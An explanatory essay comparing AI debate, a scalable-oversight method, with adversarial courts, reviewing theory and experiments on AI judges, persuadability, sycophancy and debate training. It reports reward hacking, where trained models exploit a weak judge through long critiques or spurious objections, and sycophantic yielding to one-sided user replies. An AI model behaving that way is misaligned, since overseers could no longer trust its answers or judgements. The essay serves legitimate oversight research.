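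Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published studies support a claim, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check studies at random without knowing where the mistakes are. One pick has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake, and ten independent picks have about a 95% chance. But if Alice lists only 50 studies, a single mistake would leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single mistake.

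Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could need substantially fewer checks for such arguments if the debaters can only ask for human judgements and can't look inside the reasoning behind them. Reducing the checks substantially would require a different assumption about human judgement, or arguments with some extra structure.

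Chen, Kalai and Xi questioned the use of two debaters in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) and designed methods in which a single AI proves to a human that its work is correct. According to Li and colleagues, these methods need either a calculation that still works when a small share of the answers are wrong or human judgements with a special mathematical structure. Delicate arguments therefore remain difficult even without an opposing debater.

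*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that most of the theory treats AI as having more computing power than people, when its advantage may come more from having learned facts that people haven't. A judge can follow a calculation one step at a time, but if two systems disagree about how often a type of brake fails, the judge may need new data that logical argument can't supply.

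### Where courts differ from the theory

AI debaters can choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues contrasted this with a legal case, where a lawyer can't switch sides after discovering that the opponent is right. When a legal question has one correct answer, somebody in court usually has to argue for the wrong one. This guarantees that the judge hears an opposing argument, but it also rewards one side for keeping the judge confused.

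Debaters in the theory are also fairly evenly matched, which developers can arrange by using two copies of one model, but litigants have only the advocacy they can afford. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial system achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate, which can lead to large inequalities. An inquisitorial system may then be better because the state controls the spending. In the 100-claim example, a poor litigant might be the weaker opponent who gives the judge a 25% chance, or might not respond at all. Cheap AI could narrow this gap if it helps poorer litigants find real errors, although it also helps richer opponents write more claims to check.

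The theorems also assume that every question has a correct answer, even if finding it would take a great deal of human thought. Some legal questions do, such as whether a case exists or whether a quotation appears in it. But two careful judges may hear everything and still disagree about whether an employer acted reasonably or what sentence a crime deserves. Debate can still expose false statements in these cases, but if the last disputed point is a value judgement, training debaters to win teaches them to predict what a particular judge will accept. Courts deal with this partly by having several people share the decision, as in juries and panels of judges, though this doesn't make any of them right.

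A court must also decide cases where the evidence is closely balanced. In many civil cases, the party bringing the claim wins if its claim is just more likely than not to be true, much like a majority of 50 out of 99. Developers can discard an answer when its supporting argument is too delicate, but a judge who rejected every delicate argument would in effect rule against whichever side had to prove its case.

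The hardest issues for an adversarial court are those that both sides want to avoid. Milgrom and Roberts's result does not hold here because no party wants the truth known. A company and an injured customer may both prefer a confidential settlement that hides a dangerous defect from other customers. Two firms that filed unchecked AI research may both have reasons not to dispute citations. Judges are sometimes required to consider such an issue themselves. US federal judges, for instance, must consider whether they have the power to hear a case even if both parties want it heard. For most other issues, the principle in *Sineneng-Smith* discourages judges from building a case that neither side has made.

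Two AI debaters have less reason to stay silent about each other's errors, since each gains by exposing the other's. But two copies of the same model may have learned the same falsehood, and then neither can expose it, even with a strong incentive to win. The judge would have to check the claim against a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as the original court record.

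## Experiments with AI advocates before weaker or AI judges

Theory shows how opposing advocates can help an ideal judge, but an actual judge may guess or side with the better writer. Researchers can easily test whether an AI judge does either, because they can give it the same case many times and change only who argues it.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested AI advocates on 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer. Four advocate models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) read a summary of each case and argued both sides, producing 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each.

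For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random and one argument for each side, always by different advocates. A judge model read the facts, the legal question and both arguments, then named the winner. They ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge configurations, some of which used the same model with more or less reasoning.

### How much the advocate matters

Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so if a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate should win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability, or how far a decision depends on who argued each side, as the departure from half. For a pair of advocates, the score is:

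|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The score is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

| | Range across the 20 judges | Stronger advocate's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of advocates | 0.08 to 0.20 | 58% to 70% |
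| Most unequal pair | 0.13 to 0.41 | 63% to 91% |

All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The larger commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) had average scores of about 0.10 to 0.13. Even with these models as judges, the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair won 66% to 79% of the time.

The lowest scores are closer to zero than they look, because the formula counts a lead by either advocate, even one that arises by chance. Each score comes from about 100 trials per pair, and a judge that flipped a coin in every trial would still produce an average score of about 0.04.

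### Two reasons for a low score

A judge model may score low because it works out its own answer and sticks to it even when the other side has the better writer, which a court might want. It may also score low because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks almost at random, and no court could use a judge like that.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score when it used minimal reasoning. Suttle and Lillis then repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the two sides reversed. GPT-5-nano changed its ruling 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random rulings. It chose the first party about half the time overall, so a simple test for bias towards the first speaker would not have revealed the problem.

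Other judges changed their rulings in 11% to 38% of these trials. Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position. Mistral Small, for example, ruled for the first party only 35% of the time.

Some of these changes would have happened without the swap, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the follow-up tests, changed its ruling in 11% of trials. But it also departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs with no arguments, so the order may have made little difference. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer only 3% of the time but changed 18% of its rulings after the swap. A court that used such a model could run every case in both orders and send any case with conflicting results to a person.

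### When only one side argues

Suttle and Lillis also asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. In a second version, the judge could also see its own first ruling. The table gives the share of rulings that changed, next to each judge's average score when it heard both sides.

| Judge model | Score with both sides | Changed after one-sided argument | Changed when it also saw its first ruling |
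|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.08–0.09 | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0.10–0.12 | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 0.10–0.11 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.10–0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the one-sided tests), larger budget | 0.10–0.11 | 7% | 10% |

These five judges look similar when they are given arguments from both sides, but a single argument changed most of the small models' rulings and few of the larger models'. This is good evidence that the larger models' low scores partly reflect their own analysis and that the small models compare arguments poorly.

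Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception. It gave way much more often when the argument appeared as a user's reply to its first ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Two opposing advocates largely remove the problem, because the model has no single user to agree with. However, a court that used AI to review undefended debt claims would be using it where one-sided argument is most dangerous.

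### Legal content or style

A judge should respond to better legal points, not only to better prose. To separate the two effects, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judges. One version had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, while the other had read only the facts and the legal question. The version with the real arguments won more often in all eight pairings of model and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Legal content therefore seems to matter, though the effect was small.

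The judges were also usually less persuadable in Irish cases than in American ones. Models were probably trained on more American law, so they may be better at recognising a good American argument. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference could come from the particular cases chosen.

Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.116, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may therefore reward features that people don't value, but the graduates disagreed too often to be a reliable standard for comparison.

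Different judges also favored different tactics. When one side made more separate arguments than the other, the four Qwen configurations ruled for that side 55% to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro ruled against it about as often. A litigant who knew which model would decide the case could tailor the brief to that model.

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.10 is high or low. People pay for good lawyers partly because they expect advocacy to affect close cases before human judges too.

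### Precedent and sympathy

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* compared AI with human judges, but it varied the case instead of the advocate. GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The defendant was a military commander who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether convicting him of aiding its crimes required that he had specifically directed his help towards them.

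Half of the participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that favored reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in post-war reconciliation, or unrepentant and openly contemptuous of the tribunal. This difference should not have affected the legal question. The researchers ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction.

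| | GPT-4o | Federal judges |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 98% | 65% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 76% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. The human judges were significantly harder on the unsympathetic defendant, though none mentioned sympathy in their reasons. They also upheld the conviction more often when precedent was against it, but with only 31 judges, that may be chance.

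GPT-4o behaved much like the students, and so did most of the newer models in the reruns. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, since this would imply that students are better judges than experienced professionals. That argument is not conclusive, because students could be better at following precedent and still be worse at other parts of judging, such as recognising when a rule would produce an unjust result. The precedent was also only persuasive, so judges were not required to follow it.

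GPT-4o appears to have applied the law competently in this case, but both sides' briefs had the same human authors throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a better advocate would have led the model to depart from the precedent.

### A grader that missed weak legal work

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* shows how badly an AI grader can misjudge legal writing. In the study, three models took the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. They had to write a judgment, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4o graded their answers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

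| Author of the answer | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

For the use of legal provisions, the human examiners gave each of the three answers 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28. GPT-4o also gave high marks to Bielik's judgment, which was dated before the appeal it decided. The examiners admitted that the answers had seemed legally sound at first glance, so people can make the same mistake if they don't read closely.

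The grader, GPT-4o, had the correct analysis to compare the three answers with, but it barely distinguished the best from the worst. If a judge model can't do that, hearing from two advocates may not help it much. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and three answers are a small sample.

### Early debate tests

Researchers who test debate between AI systems mostly use questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judge is right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations.

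The researchers compared debate with two other setups. In one, the judge had no help. In the other, the judge could question a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI advocates more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the improvement. When a single adviser argued without an opponent, making it more persuasive made the judges less accurate.

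Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether this result extends beyond hidden stories. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated questions from nine sets that covered reading, mathematics, logic, science and images, and four AI models served as judges. Debate led to more accurate judgments than a single adviser on all nine sets. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see. On the other questions, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

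Much of the benefit in the story experiment therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. A court judge who has the full record but no time to read it may benefit in the same way, while one who has already read the main cases may gain much less.

The researchers also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges were as likely to believe an adviser who chose the wrong answer as one who chose the right answer. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges accepted far fewer of the wrong answers but also slightly fewer of the right ones.

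### When a critic helps

Newer experiments help explain why debate works in some settings and not in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

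The researchers scored each judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings, including the most capable ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 arguing before Opus 4.5. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

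In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. The judge also checked the solution much less often once it had seen a critique, and summarised the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. The two problems occurred together, so five pairings can't show which mattered more. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

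### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three short arguments from each side written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

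Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. In a separate group who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but 58% is only a little better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance, since the groups had only about 90 and 80 people.

Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. People in another group read a debate and then discussed it for several minutes, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63% before the discussion to 62% after it.

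Results for AI judges varied widely:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small Google model, were statistically significant. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had few errors to correct. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how they would handle questions beyond their knowledge, but Gemma's fall shows that hearing both sides can make a weak judge perform worse.

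Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. Seven copies of one model made a poor panel, because judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%.

### What happens when advocates train to win

In most of these tests, the models argued without extra training in debate. The original debate proposal intended models to be trained to win, but such training can also reward tricks that fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers.

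When the first model trained alone, its solutions earned more and more approval, but its accuracy eventually fell because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. The team then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The gain was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because developers often have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

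The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues believe that training through debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. They also report that in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections even as the solver became more accurate.

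### Influence and accuracy are different measures

Two judges can both have a persuadability score of 0.25 but differ in accuracy. Suppose the stronger advocate has the better case in 50 of 100 disputes. One judge rules correctly in all 50 of these and in half of the rest, so the stronger advocate wins 75 times and the judge is right 75% of the time. A second judge sides with the stronger advocate 75% of the time regardless of who has the better case, and is right only half the time.

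Debate tests can tell these judges apart because researchers know the correct answers. Researchers have no such answers for the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, where experienced judges disagreed about the law. Debate has also been tried on subjective questions, where researchers could not measure accuracy either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their prior beliefs. If this also happens with legal questions, an AI advocate may serve some clients better than others, since it has to argue for whichever side uses it.

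### What could carry over to courts

The danger of hearing only one side is the finding most likely to apply in real courts, because legal and debate tests both support it. The size of the effect may differ, since in most of the experiments a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, while creditors in undefended debt cases may be right much more often. But a judge who is poor at spotting false claims will still approve the ones creditors make.

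Length limits probably carry over to courts too. Courts would face the same trade-off, since a party with a complicated but correct objection may need the extra space.

Some AI judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and people may do the same. A law clerk who sees that the opponent has challenged three citations may assume the others are sound. None of these studies measured this in human judges, so a court should test it before changing how clerks work.

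The accuracy figures should not be expected to hold in court. Khan and colleagues' judges knew which quotations were real, an advantage that a judge reading a brief usually lacks. The debate questions also usually had one true answer, while some legal disputes depend on value judgements.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of test by using legal questions with known answers, such as whether a court opinion supports the claim a brief makes about it. Advocate models of different strengths could argue both sides before the same judge model, with the opinion available to all of them. Researchers could then measure how often the stronger advocate wins and how often the judge is right.
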